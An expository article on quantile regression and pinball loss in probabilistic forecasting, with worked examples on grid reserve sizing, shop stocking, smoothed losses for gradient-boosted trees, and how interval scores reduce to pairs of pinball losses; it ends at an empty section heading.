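# Pinball loss and quantile regression in probabilistic forecasting, and the cost of fitting each quantile separately

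## What is a quantile forecast?

A quantile forecast predicts the value that a future quantity will stay at or below with a stated probability. If the 0.9 quantile forecast for tomorrow's peak electricity demand is 30,000 megawatts, the peak should exceed that figure on about one such day in ten. Quantile forecasts are a form of probabilistic forecasting, which describes the range of possible outcomes and their probabilities, whereas a point forecast gives a single best guess. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) lists hospital capacity, power supply, financial risk and floods among the areas where decisions require more than a best guess. Forecasters usually produce quantile forecasts with quantile regression, which the econometricians Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced in 1978. It fits a model by minimising the pinball loss, which penalises forecasts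 that are too low at one rate and forecasts that are too high at another.

### Reserve power for tomorrow

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's power grid, has to decide each day how much spare capacity to buy for the next. It schedules power plants a day ahead, using forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output. Because those forecasts are always somewhat wrong, it also pays plants and batteries to stand ready to produce more or less than scheduled. CAISO (2025) calls this spare capacity "imbalance reserves" and sizes it to the expected gap between the day-ahead forecasts and real-time conditions.

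To size the reserve, the operator needs to know how large the forecast error could plausibly get. A best guess of the error doesn't help, because it is roughly zero if the forecasts are sound, and a grid with zero upward reserve would run short about half the time. ESIG's *An Imbalance Reserve Product to Manage Uncertainty* (2024) records that the original design based the upward and downward requirements on quantile regression estimates of the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles. A percentile is a quantile with its level written out of a hundred. For an existing reserve product, CAISO had used a histogram of past errors. In slides proposing the change, CAISO argued that a regression on the forecast load, wind and solar output would give a more accurate requirement because the amount could vary with the conditions.

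Unlike a point forecast, a quantile forecast lets a grid operator choose which percentile to buy reserves for, based on cost and how much risk it will accept. For the product's launch on 1 May 2026, CAISO lowered the level from the 97.5th to the 90th percentile. CAISO's *Comments on 4/16 DAME Configurable Parameters Working Group Meeting* (2026) records differing views on the change. Staff of the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator, estimated that it would cut reserve awards by roughly 30 to 40% and thought the cut was too small. They pointed out that in 2024 operators had made manual adjustments at the 97.5th percentile in only 3% of hours, and had made none in 48%. CAISO's market monitor wanted CAISO to be ready to go below the 90th percentile if prices were too high. The California Energy Storage Alliance did not oppose the launch settings, but warned that smaller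 requirements and looser rules would leave operators with reserves they did not trust, and that they would return to manual adjustments, which might cost more.

### From a distribution to its quantiles

Write Y for the future value and x for everything the forecaster knows when making the forecast: the date, the weather forecast, recent sales. The conditional distribution of Y given x assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes in that particular situation. One way to write it down is the cumulative distribution function, or CDF:

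F(y | x) = P(Y ≤ y | X = x)

This is the probability that the outcome is at most y, and it climbs from 0 to 1 as y grows. It answers questions such as "how likely is it that demand stays within 30 units?" A planner usually has the reverse question: how many units give a 90% chance of having enough? The quantile function answers that one. For a level τ between 0 and 1,

Q(τ | x) = inf{ y : F(y | x) ≥ τ },

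which is the smallest value at which the CDF reaches τ. ("Inf" stands for infimum, the greatest lower bound of a set.) The number Q(τ | x) is the conditional quantile at level τ, and the quantile at τ = 0.5 is the median. Where the CDF is continuous and strictly increasing, the quantile function is simply its inverse. The more careful definition matters where the CDF has flat stretches, so that a whole range of values would serve, or jumps, so that no value has a cumulative probability of exactly τ. Someone who predicts quantiles at a dense grid of levels has in effect estimated the entire distribution, as Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2024), in *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*, point out.

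For a given x, a quantile never decreases as its level rises. If τ₁ < τ₂, every y with F(y | x) ≥ τ₂ also has F(y | x) ≥ τ₁, so the smallest y that satisfies the second condition cannot be larger than the smallest that satisfies the first. Hence Q(τ₁ | x) ≤ Q(τ₂ | x). For example, a stock level with a 90% chance of being enough cannot be smaller than the lowest level with a 50% chance. The two quantiles can be equal when a single outcome carries a lot of probability. The rule does not apply across different values of x, so the 0.9 quantile for a quiet Tuesday may be lower than the median for the day before a holiday. The quantiles of a true distribution always follow this rule, but estimates that a forecaster fits one at a time can break it, a fault known as quantile crossing.

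### Ten daily demands

Suppose a shop sells something perishable, and its records contain ten days that resembled tomorrow in every respect the shop can observe. We can tabulate the CDF of tomorrow's demand by sorting the demands from those days in ascending order and giving each a probability of one tenth.

| Demand y | 12 | 15 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 21 | 23 | 26 | 31 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
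| F(y) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The τ quantile is the demand above the first entry in the lower row that is at least τ. The median is 20, although any number from 20 to 21 splits the sample in half and many textbooks would give the midpoint, 20.5. The 0.9 quantile is 31. At every level above 0.9, the quantile is 48, so ten observations are too few to distinguish the 0.95 quantile from the 0.99 quantile.

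The mean of the sample is 23. A shop that stocked 23 units would run short on three of the ten days, by 3, 8 and 25 units, for a total of 36. Its leftovers on the other days would also total 36 units. Shortages and leftovers balance this way around the mean of any sample, however the shortages are spread. Here, 25 of the 36 units of unmet demand fall on a single day. Ten days with demands between 21 and 25 could also have a mean of 23, and a stock of 25 would then always be enough. The mean is the same in both cases, but the 0.9 quantile is 31 in the first and at most 25 in the second.

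Stocking 31 units would leave the shop 17 units short on one of the ten days, with 97 units left over in total. Whether that is a good trade depends on what a lost sale costs compared with a spoiled item.

### Forecast intervals

A forecast interval, or prediction interval, is a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability, 1−α. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, and a forecaster can use the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles as the lower and upper bounds. The interval's coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside it, and its width is the upper bound minus the lower.

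For the ten demands, this interval runs from 12 to 31, a width of 19. It extends 8 units below the median and 11 above it. It contains nine of the ten demands instead of the intended eight because the lower bound is one of the observed values, which carries a tenth of the probability. Two quantiles give exactly the intended coverage when the distribution is continuous.

A forecaster can easily increase coverage by widening the interval. An interval from 0 to 1,000 would contain every demand on the list, but it would be too wide for a shopkeeper to use.

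A forecast interval is also easy to confuse with a confidence interval, which concerns a fixed but unknown parameter such as the long-run mean. Tyralis and Papacharalampous note that people mostly associate statistical modelling with inference about parameters, though there is a case for making the prediction of future events its ultimate goal. The formula for a forecast interval in ordinary linear regression, which Statnett, the Norwegian grid operator, gives in a comparison of forecasting methods, makes the difference visible:

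ŷ(x₀) ± t · s · √(1 + x₀ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x₀)

Here ŷ(x₀) is the point forecast for new inputs x₀, s is the standard deviation of the residuals (the past errors of the fit), X is the table of past inputs and t is a critical value from Student's t-distribution. The second term under the root represents uncertainty about the fitted coefficients, which shrinks as data accumulate. The 1 represents the scatter of the new outcome, which more data does not reduce. Without the 1, the formula gives a confidence interval for the mean.

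With the ten demands and no inputs, the second term is 1/10 and s is about 10.4. The 80% confidence interval for the mean then runs from 18.5 to 27.5, and only four of the ten demands lie inside it. The 80% forecast interval runs from 7.9 to 38.1. With ten thousand similar days, the confidence interval would shrink to about a tenth of a unit either side of the mean, while the forecast interval would still extend about 13 units each way. A manager who read the confidence interval as a range for tomorrow's sales would be wrong on most days. The regression formula also has a weakness, because it assumes normally distributed errors and so places its bounds symmetrically. Its lower bound of 7.9 is well below any demand the shop has seen.

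### Right on average, wrong in the case at hand

Average coverage, also called marginal coverage, is the share of all outcomes that fall inside their intervals. Conditional coverage is the probability that the outcome falls inside its interval given the inputs, P(L(x) ≤ Y ≤ U(x) | X = x), where L and U are the interval's lower and upper bounds. If conditional coverage equals 1−α for every x, average coverage also equals 1−α, but the converse does not hold.

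A café might have quiet days half the time, with demand spread evenly between 18 and 22, and busy days the other half, with demand spread evenly between 10 and 30. The owner wants an 80% interval and uses 14 to 26 every day. This interval contains demand on all the quiet days and 60% of the busy ones, so it covers exactly 80% on average, but it is far too wide on quiet days and too narrow on busy ones. Intervals that use the inputs to identify the type of day would run from 18.4 to 21.6 on quiet days and from 12 to 28 on busy ones. They would cover 80% in both cases, with an average width of 9.6 instead of 12.

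Statnett had the same problem when it forecast the power that a balancing market would send through the Skagerrak cables between Norway and Denmark. Its congestion software uses the forecast interval to build scenarios, so a bound at an impossible value can trigger unnecessary action. One method put the same margin around every point forecast. Over about 58 days of test data, it reached exactly the target coverage of 80%, with an average width of 175 megawatts, but its interval included imports even when the cables had no capacity left for them. Quantile regression, with one model for the 0.1 quantile and another for the 0.9 quantile, also covered 80%, so average coverage alone would not have distinguished the two methods. However, its intervals were narrower, averaging 151 megawatts, and its bounds changed with the conditions. They still included impossible values, though less often.

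Conditional coverage is hard to check because the same combination of inputs seldom occurs twice. A workable substitute is to group forecasts by the value they predict. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses this method and finds miscalibration in Moirai-Small, whose forecasts of hourly air pollution had looked well calibrated by standard measures. When the model predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 0.1 quantile instead of the expected 10%. When it predicted low values, fewer than 10% did, and the two errors cancelled in the average.

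### Other ways to express an uncertain forecast

A probabilistic forecast can take several forms, including a set of quantiles. A parametric forecast assumes a family of distributions, such as the normal or Student's t, and predicts its parameters. Every quantile can then be calculated, but the quantiles are only as good as the choice of family. Other models simulate many paths of the future, and the user calculates quantiles from them. The paths also preserve the links between one hour and the next, which separate quantiles for each hour do not. Residual bootstrapping adds randomly drawn past errors to a point forecast. It works with any model, but in its plain form the spread is the same for every forecast. When Statnett drew the errors from its training data, an interval meant to cover 80% covered 74%. Quantile forecasts need no assumed family and can adapt to the inputs, but as Besher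 and colleagues observe, they give only a finite set of levels, and estimating the rest of the distribution takes further assumptions. Developers of large pretrained forecasting models have mostly accepted that limit. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) describes quantile outputs as standard among the leading models. The team replaced its earlier mixture of Student's t-distributions, which had become numerically unstable as the model grew, with nine quantiles at levels 0.1 to 0.9. A grid operator that buys reserves at the 97.5th percentile could not get that value directly from those nine quantiles.

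## Why does minimising the pinball loss give a quantile?

A grid operator that needs the 97.5th percentile can fit a model to that level directly, by setting one number in the pinball loss. If a is the forecast, y the outcome and u = y − a the error, the loss at quantile level τ is

ρτ(u) = τu if u ≥ 0

ρτ(u) = (1 − τ)|u| if u < 0

At τ = 0.9, the loss is 9 for a forecast 10 units too low and 1 for a forecast 10 units too high. The loss is also called the check function because its graph against the error is a lopsided V that looks like a check mark. At τ = 0.5, the two arms of the V are equally steep, and the loss is half the absolute error.

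Unequal penalties for forecasting too high and too low push the best forecast towards the side with the smaller penalty. Less obviously, minimising the pinball loss puts the best forecast exactly at the τ quantile, whatever the shape of the distribution.

### The derivation

Suppose the forecaster knows the distribution of Y, with CDF F and density f, and has to choose a single number a. The expected loss is

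L(a) = τ ∫ₐ^∞ (y − a) f(y) dy + (1 − τ) ∫₋∞^a (a − y) f(y) dy

The integral from a upwards is the average shortfall and the integral up to a is the average excess. To find the minimum, differentiate with respect to a, which appears both inside each integral and as one of its limits. Moving the limit has no effect to first order, because both integrands are zero at y = a. That leaves the a inside. Raising it by a small amount shrinks every shortfall by that amount, and shortfalls occur with probability 1 − F(a), so the average shortfall changes at the rate −(1 − F(a)). By the same reasoning the average excess grows at the rate F(a). Therefore

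L′(a) = −τ(1 − F(a)) + (1 − τ)F(a) = F(a) − τ

The derivative of the expected loss is zero where F(a) = τ, which defines the τ quantile. The second derivative is f(a), so this point is a minimum if the density there is positive. Ding (2024) gives the full proof in *Linear Model and Extensions*.

The distances have dropped out of the condition. Only the probability of landing on each side of the forecast remains, and this is why quantiles are so insensitive to extreme values: an outcome far above the forecast can move further away without changing the answer. Integrating the derivative also gives the price of a wrong forecast. If q is the τ quantile,

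L(a) − L(q) = ∫_q^a (F(t) − τ) dt

This is never negative, because F is at least τ at points above q and at most τ at points below q. It holds even for distributions without a density.

A forecaster who has data but does not know the distribution minimises the total loss over the sample. The totals for the shop's ten demands are as follows.

| Stock | Units short | Units left over | Loss at τ = 0.85 | Loss at τ = 0.9 |
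|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 36 | 36 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| 26 | 27 | 57 | 31.5 | 30.0 |
| 31 | 17 | 97 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| 40 | 8 | 178 | 33.5 | 25.0 |
| 48 | 0 | 250 | 37.5 | 25.0 |

At τ = 0.85 the best stock is 31. Each unit added between 26 and 31 reduces the loss by 0.85 on each of two days and adds 0.15 on each of the other eight, a net reduction of 0.5. Beyond 31, an extra unit reduces the loss by 0.85 on only one day and adds 0.15 on each of the other nine, a net increase of 0.5. If the busiest day had brought 480 customers instead of 48, the best stock would still be 31.

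At τ = 0.9, every value from 31 to 48 minimises the pinball loss. Raising the forecast by one unit within that range lowers the loss by 0.9 on one day and raises it by 0.1 on each of the other nine, so the total doesn't change. The sample CDF is flat at 0.9 between 31 and 48, and by convention statisticians take the smallest of the tied values, 31.

### The price of a shortage

The loss has a literal meaning for the shop. Let each missed sale cost c_u and each spoiled item c_o. The expected cost of stocking a units is then c_u times the average shortfall plus c_o times the average excess, which equals (c_u + c_o) times the expected pinball loss at

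τ = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

So the cheapest amount to stock is the quantile at that level. If a missed sale costs the shop 8.50 in profit and a spoiled item costs 1.50, then τ is 0.85 and the shop should stock 31. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after the seller who must order tomorrow's papers today. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) traces the link between this loss and quantiles to decision theory textbooks from the 1960s, well before anyone used the loss for regression.

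The formula also gives the cost ratio implied by a chosen quantile. Buying reserves at the 97.5th percentile is optimal if a missing megawatt costs 39 times as much as a surplus one. At the 90th percentile, CAISO's launch level, the ratio is 9. This assumes that costs rise in proportion to the size of the error, which may not be true of a shortage that ends in a blackout.

### Quantile regression

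To let the forecast depend on inputs, replace the single number a with a function of x. In the linear case the forecast is xᵀβ, where β holds p coefficients including an intercept, and the estimate for level τ minimises

Σᵢ ρτ(yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ)

over the n observations. Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, showed that this estimator extends the ordinary sample quantile to the linear model.

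The median version is much older. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, recounts that in the eighteenth century Boscovich, and later Laplace, fitted lines by minimising the sum of absolute residuals while requiring the residuals to average zero. Edgeworth dropped that requirement in 1888 and gave a workable algorithm. The method was then little used until the 1950s, when it was recognised as a linear programme (a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints), which the new simplex algorithm could solve. Its users valued the median because it is less sensitive to outliers than the mean. Koenker knew of nobody before the mid-1970s who had thought other quantiles worth modelling.

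The linear programme splits each residual into two non-negative parts, uᵢ for the amount by which the forecast is too low and vᵢ for the amount by which it is too high:

minimise Σᵢ [τuᵢ + (1 − τ)vᵢ] over β, u and v

subject to yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ = uᵢ − vᵢ, uᵢ ≥ 0 and vᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

The constraints allow both parts to be positive, but this can't happen at the optimum, because subtracting the same amount from both would lower the objective without changing their difference. At least one part is therefore zero at the optimum, and the objective equals the pinball loss.

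If a linear programme has a solution, at least one lies at a corner of the region its constraints allow. Here, a corner is a fit that passes exactly through p observations. The simplex algorithm moves from corner to corner, and *Efficient Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Quantile Regression* (2023) credits Barrodale and Roberts with a version for any number of inputs. For large samples, most software uses the interior-point method that Portnoy and Koenker published in 1997, which moves through the inside of the region towards the best corner. According to *A Pathwise Coordinate Descent Algorithm for LASSO Penalized Quantile Regression* (2025), its computing time grows linearly with the sample size, while the simplex method's grows quadratically. The interior-point method becomes very slow, or runs out of memory, when there are about as many inputs as observations. Changing the quantile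 level changes only the weights τ and 1 − τ in the objective, not the constraints, so solving each level from scratch repeats much of the work.

### Counting residuals

At the optimum, no small change to β can lower the loss. Take the intercept. Suppose N residuals are negative, meaning that N outcomes lie below the fitted surface, and Z residuals are exactly zero. Raising the intercept slightly costs 1 − τ for each of the N + Z outcomes on or below the surface and saves τ for each of the rest. For this not to pay, N + Z must be at least τn. Lowering the intercept doesn't pay either, which requires N to be at most τn. If the data have no special alignment, the surface passes through at most p points, so Z ≤ p and

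N/n ≤ τ ≤ (N + p)/n

For the ten demands at τ = 0.85, the fit is 31. Eight demands fall strictly below it (N = 8) and the model has one coefficient (p = 1), so 0.85 lies between N/10 = 0.8 and (N + p)/10 = 0.9. With 1,000 observations, five coefficients and τ = 0.9, between 895 and 900 outcomes must fall strictly below the fit.

This holds even if the linear model is badly wrong, which is reassuring but also makes it a weak guarantee. It applies only to the data used for fitting, and with 100 coefficients instead of five, the number of those observations below the fit could be anywhere from 800 to 900. Errors on quiet and busy days can also cancel in the count, as they can in average coverage. Adding an indicator for busy days helps, because the same argument applies to its coefficient, so the count must also be right among the busy days. If the indicator is the only input, the regression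 returns the sample quantile of each group, a case Koenker discusses for treated and untreated patients.

### How precise is an estimated quantile?

In a sample of n independent outcomes, the share at or below the true quantile q will not be exactly τ. It varies around τ with variance τ(1 − τ)/n, like the share of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The estimate has to move away from q to make up the difference. How far it must move depends on how many outcomes there are nearby. Where the density is f, a gap of 0.01 in probability takes a move of about 0.01/f. In large samples, then, the estimate is roughly normal around q with variance

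τ(1 − τ) / (n f(q)²)

Arellano (2009), in *Quantile methods*, points out that the two parts of the formula have opposite effects on precision in the tails. For 100 draws from a standard normal distribution, the standard errors at levels 0.5, 0.95 and 0.99 are about 0.13, 0.21 and 0.37. From the median to the 0.99 quantile, the numerator falls from 0.25 to 0.0099, which alone would make the estimate five times as precise, but the density falls by a factor of fifteen. The tail estimate is therefore about a third as precise, and a forecaster would need about nine times as much data to estimate the 0.99 quantile as well as the median. These figures still overstate the precision in the tail, because only one of the 100 draws is expected to lie above the 0.99 quantile and the normal approximation is poor with so few.

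When a is close to q, the expected loss exceeds its minimum by about f(q)(a − q)²/2. Where the density is low, the loss curve is nearly flat around q, so a small sampling error can move the minimum a long way.

Two quantiles estimated from the same data have related errors, whether or not the forecaster fits them together. An unusually large number of low outcomes pulls both down. For levels τ₁ and τ₂ with densities f₁ and f₂ at the two quantiles, the large-sample covariance is

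(min(τ₁, τ₂) − τ₁τ₂) / (n f₁ f₂)

The densities cancel in the correlation, which is about 0.69 between the estimates of the 0.9 and 0.95 quantiles but only 0.05 between those of the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles. The errors in the two bounds of a 90% interval are therefore almost independent. With 100 standard normal draws, the estimated width of that interval has a standard error of about 0.29, and the true width is 3.29.

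In regression the variance of β̂ takes a similar form. If the linear model is correct it is approximately

τ(1 − τ) H⁻¹ E[xxᵀ] H⁻¹ / n, where H = E[f(xᵀβ | x) xxᵀ]

and f(· | x) is the density of the outcome given the inputs. Bassett and Koenker reached their result by a long road. They first derived an exact formula that summed over every way of choosing p observations from n, which for three coefficients and 100 observations means 161,700 terms, and only later found that it settled into a simple normal limit. The practical difficulty now is the density, which the forecaster has to estimate with some choice of smoothing. Ding suggests the bootstrap instead, which refits the model to resampled data and measures how much the coefficients vary.

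### Other losses that give a quantile

A loss is consistent for a quantity if reporting that quantity minimises the expected loss. Forecasts are often scored with a loss that is not consistent for the quantity they report, and this can produce absurd rankings. Gneiting simulated 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster reported the true conditional mean, which it knew, and another reported 0.05 every day. The constant forecast had the lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the median minimises expected absolute error and the median of this asset's value was less than half its mean.

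The pinball loss is consistent for the τ quantile, and strictly so for distributions with a finite mean, but other losses are too. Gneiting, drawing on work by Thomson and by Saerens, gives the whole family. Under mild smoothness conditions, a loss is consistent for the τ quantile if and only if it has the form

S(a, y) = (1{y ≤ a} − τ)(g(a) − g(y))

where 1{y ≤ a} is 1 if the outcome is at or below the forecast and 0 otherwise, and g is any function that never decreases. Strict consistency needs g to be strictly increasing. Choosing g(a) = a gives the pinball loss. For positive quantities g could be the logarithm, in which case forecasting 20 when the outcome is 40 costs as much as forecasting 200 when it is 400. These losses share a minimiser because an increasing transformation preserves order: the 0.9 quantile of log demand is the log of the 0.9 quantile of demand. The mean has no such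 property.

If adding the same constant to the forecast and the outcome leaves the loss unchanged, so that an error of 5 megawatts gives the same loss at any level of demand, then g(a) − g(y) can depend only on a − y. This forces g to be linear, which gives the pinball loss up to a constant factor. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) proves this for the pair of quantiles that bound an interval. It also shows that g must be linear if the loss scales with the units, so that doubling the forecast and outcome doubles the loss, and meets the theorem's differentiability condition where the two differ. A retailer that cares about percentage errors might want neither the shift property nor the scaling property. The choice of g matters most when the model is wrong, because two consistent losses can then lead to different fits, even though both would pick out the true quantile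 function if the model could express it.

### The kink at zero

The pinball loss has no derivative at zero, because its slope jumps there, and its second derivative is zero everywhere else. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) notes that the other consistent losses generally have no derivative at that point either, so changing g does not remove the problem.

The kink in the pinball loss hardly matters for many methods. *Fast Algorithms for the Quantile Regression Process* (2019) observes that with continuous outcomes, the kink affects only the few observations that a linear model fits exactly. Neural networks usually learn by following the slope of the loss, and at the kink they can use any value between the slopes on either side.

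Gradient-boosted trees have more trouble. These models add up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. XGBoost, a popular implementation, uses second derivatives to decide how large each correction should be. If gᵢ and hᵢ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the current forecast for observation i, the correction in a leaf of the tree is

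w = −Σgᵢ / (Σhᵢ + λ)

with λ a penalty on large corrections. The algorithm chooses its splits with a similar formula. Under the pinball loss every hᵢ is zero or undefined, which leaves only λ in the denominator. The Python version of XGBoost gets around this by setting each hᵢ to the observation's weight, normally 1. The split formula can then count outcomes on each side of the forecast, but it cannot tell how far away they are. In a leaf of 100 observations at τ = 0.95, with 20 outcomes above the forecast, the first derivatives add up to −15 whether those outcomes are one unit too high or a hundred. Yao and Franklin (2026), in *Convolution Smoothed Quantile Regression for XGBoost*, argue that this gives up some of the speed and efficiency that second derivatives normally bring.

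The alternative is to round off the kink. Every consistent loss has the form above, so a smooth substitute will generally have its minimum somewhere other than the quantile. Yao and Franklin compare three kinds of smoothing.

The Huber version keeps the weights τ and 1 − τ but replaces |u| with u²/(2v) when |u| is smaller than v, and with |u| − v/2 when it is larger. Its second derivative is positive only for errors within v of zero, where the loss is a lopsided squared error. Minimising a lopsided squared error gives an expectile, which usually lies closer to the centre of the distribution than the quantile at the same level. For a standard normal outcome, the 0.95 expectile is about 1.14, while the 0.95 quantile is 1.64. An interval between the 0.05 and 0.95 expectiles would cover about 75% of outcomes instead of 90%, so setting v too large tends to make intervals too narrow.

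The arctan version replaces the jump in slope with a gradual curve:

(τ − 0.5 + arctan(u/s)/π) u + s/π

Its second derivative is positive everywhere, though very small for large errors. The smoothing parameter s sets how gradual the curve is.

Convolution smoothing takes a weighted average of the pinball loss over nearby errors,

ℓₕ(u) = ∫ ρτ(v) Kₕ(v − u) dv

where the kernel Kₕ is a bell-shaped or similar set of weights whose spread is proportional to h. An earlier proposal by Horowitz smoothed the jump directly and lost convexity, so that an optimiser could get stuck in a false minimum. The convolution is convex for any h as long as the weights are non-negative. Its bias is also easy to work out, because averaging the loss in this way is equivalent to adding random noise to each outcome. The minimiser is the τ quantile of the outcome plus the noise, and for outer quantiles that normally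 means an interval that is too wide. With a standard normal outcome and normal weights, the 0.95 quantile moves from 1.64 to 1.84 at h = 0.5 and to 2.33 at h = 1.

Yao and Franklin tested these losses on simulated and measured fine-particle air pollution. The simulation had 50 sites with occasional smoke spikes, and the measurements came from 53 monitoring sites in northern California in 2018, a year of severe wildfires. In each test, the model predicted pollution at a site excluded from its training data. These are the results for 90% intervals with a separate set of trees for each bound. Width is a fraction of the range of the data. The interval score combines width with a penalty for misses, so a lower score is better.

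| Loss | Simulated: coverage | Width | Score | California: coverage | Width | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinball, unsmoothed | 86% | 0.19 | 50.4 | 91% | 0.26 | 32.6 |
| Huber | 75% | 0.15 | 57.5 | 74% | 0.11 | 25.9 |
| Arctan | 96% | 0.24 | 53.4 | 99% | 0.64 | 66.1 |
| Convolution, Laplace kernel | 95% | 0.22 | 52.8 | 97% | 0.24 | 25.4 |
| Convolution, Gaussian kernel | 93% | 0.20 | 51.0 | 98% | 0.30 | 30.0 |

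As expected, Huber intervals are narrow and miss far too often, while the arctan and convolution intervals cover more than 90%. When Yao and Franklin increased the smoothing parameter from 0.1 to 1.0 in the simulation, with one set of trees predicting both bounds, Huber coverage fell from 82% to 69%. Gaussian convolution coverage rose from 90% to 99% as its intervals widened from 0.18 to 0.42, and the arctan intervals became wider than the range of the data.

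It is less clear whether smoothing is worth the bias. In the simulation, the unsmoothed loss had the best interval score despite covering only 86% of outcomes. It also had the best average pinball loss across ten quantile levels, although light smoothing raised that loss by only 1 to 3%. On the California data, the Laplace kernel did clearly better, with a narrower interval that covered more outcomes. That advantage disappeared when one set of trees predicted both bounds. The unsmoothed loss had an interval score of 20.6, compared with 25.6 for the Laplace kernel, though the unsmoothed intervals covered only 87% of outcomes. Smoothing did help estimate the chance that pollution would exceed the federal daily limit of 35 micrograms per cubic metre. The California data contained 736 exceedances, and the Gaussian kernel predicted 747 while the unsmoothed loss predicted 672.

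The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the smooth losses, because Yao and Franklin chose the tree settings by minimising squared error and then used the same settings for every method. They expect smooth losses would often do better with a higher learning rate or fewer trees.

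## How do two quantiles make a forecast interval, and how is it scored?

To build an interval that covers a share 1−α of outcomes, a forecaster needs two quantiles whose levels are 1−α apart. Let the lower bound a be the quantile at some level β between 0 and α, and the upper bound b the quantile at level β + 1 − α. If the distribution is continuous,

P(a ≤ Y ≤ b) = F(b) − F(a) = (β + 1 − α) − β = 1 − α

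An 80% interval can run from the 0.1 quantile to the 0.9 quantile, or from the 0.05 quantile to the 0.85 quantile. If a waiting time has an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, the first interval runs from 1.1 to 23.0 minutes and the second from 0.5 to 19.0 minutes.

Most forecasters choose β = α/2, which leaves the same probability below the interval as above it and gives the equal-tailed interval. Brehmer and Gneiting recommend this interval partly because its endpoints are quantiles, so changing the scale of the endpoints, for example by taking logs, gives the equal-tailed interval on the new scale. It also has consistent losses, whereas the shortest interval has none for many practically relevant classes of distributions.

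Correct quantiles guarantee correct coverage, but an interval can also have correct coverage when its quantiles are wrong, and a score has to detect such errors. For example, if a forecaster aims for the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles but reports the 0.05 and 0.85 quantiles, the interval still covers 80% of outcomes, even though both bounds are too low.

### The interval score

The usual score for an equal-tailed interval is the interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972. For an interval from a to b and an outcome y, it is

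IS = (b − a) + (2/α)(a − y) if y < a

IS = b − a if a ≤ y ≤ b

IS = (b − a) + (2/α)(y − b) if y > b

A lower score is better. Raising the upper bound by one unit always adds 1 to the width, but it reduces the penalty by 2/α only when the outcome lies above the bound. These effects cancel on average when the outcome lies above the bound with probability α/2, so the best upper bound is the 1−α/2 quantile. By the same argument, the best lower bound is the α/2 quantile. The penalty per unit of a miss is 10 for an 80% interval, 40 for a 95% interval and 100 for a 98% interval.

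This balance is the one that defines the pinball loss, and the two are in fact the same thing:

interval score = (2/α) × (pinball loss of a at level α/2 + pinball loss of b at level 1−α/2)

When the outcome y is inside the interval, the lower bound is y − a below it and the upper bound is b − y above it. The pinball loss weights both distances by α/2, so the two losses sum to (α/2)(b − a). Multiplying by 2/α gives the interval's width, b − a.

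When the outcome is below the interval, both bounds are too high. The lower bound's loss is (1 − α/2)(a − y). The upper bound's loss is (α/2)(b − y), which equals (α/2)(b − a) + (α/2)(a − y). The two losses sum to (a − y) + (α/2)(b − a), and multiplying by 2/α gives the width plus (2/α)(a − y). When the outcome is above the interval, the same steps give the width plus (2/α)(y − b).

If an 80% interval runs from 10 to 30 and the outcome is 20, each bound is off by 10 in the direction weighted by 0.1. Each pinball loss is therefore 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the interval score is 10 × (1 + 1) = 20, the width of the interval. If the outcome is 35, it lies 5 above the upper bound, and the score is the width plus a penalty, 20 + 10 × 5 = 70. The pinball losses give the same score. The lower bound is 25 too low, for a loss of 0.1 × 25 = 2.5, the upper bound is 5 too low, for a loss of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and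 ten times their sum is 70.

Each pinball loss in the interval score contains only one bound. If the bounds have separate parameters and no constraint links them, minimising the total interval score therefore splits into two ordinary quantile regressions and gives the same bounds as fitting each quantile separately.

The two penalties can differ. *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues, 2018) gives the general version, with a penalty of λ₁ per unit for outcomes below the interval and λ₂ per unit for outcomes above it. The best bounds are then the 1/λ₁ and 1 − 1/λ₂ quantiles, and the interval covers 1−α if 1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂ = α. For instance, penalties of 20 and 6.67 give the 0.05 and 0.85 quantiles.

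### Why this score

Many other losses are consistent for the equal-tailed interval. Under suitable regularity conditions, essentially all of them are weighted sums of two quantile losses, one for each bound, each with its own increasing function g. Brehmer and Gneiting asked which of these losses are both translation invariant (the shift property described earlier) and symmetric. A loss is symmetric if it stays the same when the outcome and both bounds change sign and the bounds swap places.

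Only the interval score has both properties. When an outcome falls exactly on one bound, that bound's loss is zero, so the earlier argument for a linear g applies to the other bound alone. Symmetry then makes the two weights equal. The score can still vary by a positive multiplier and a term that depends only on the outcome, but neither changes which forecast has the better average score.

If symmetry were the only requirement, many more losses would qualify. For example, cubing the bounds and the outcome before calculating the interval score gives another symmetric and consistent loss, but it penalizes a miss of 5 units far more at 1,000 than at 10. For an interval from the 0.05 to the 0.85 quantile, no useful consistent loss is symmetric, which matches the unequal penalties above.

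When the outcome is a count, a consistent score may not single out one interval. Brehmer and Gneiting give the example of a quantity that takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Both 0 and 1 are valid 0.1 quantiles, and both 2 and 3 are valid 0.9 quantiles. That makes four valid 80% intervals, with coverage from 80% for the interval from 1 to 2 up to 100% for the one from 0 to 3. All four have an expected interval score of 3, because each extra unit of width reduces the expected penalty by exactly one unit, so the score gives a forecaster no reason to choose the narrowest.

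### Coverage and width on their own

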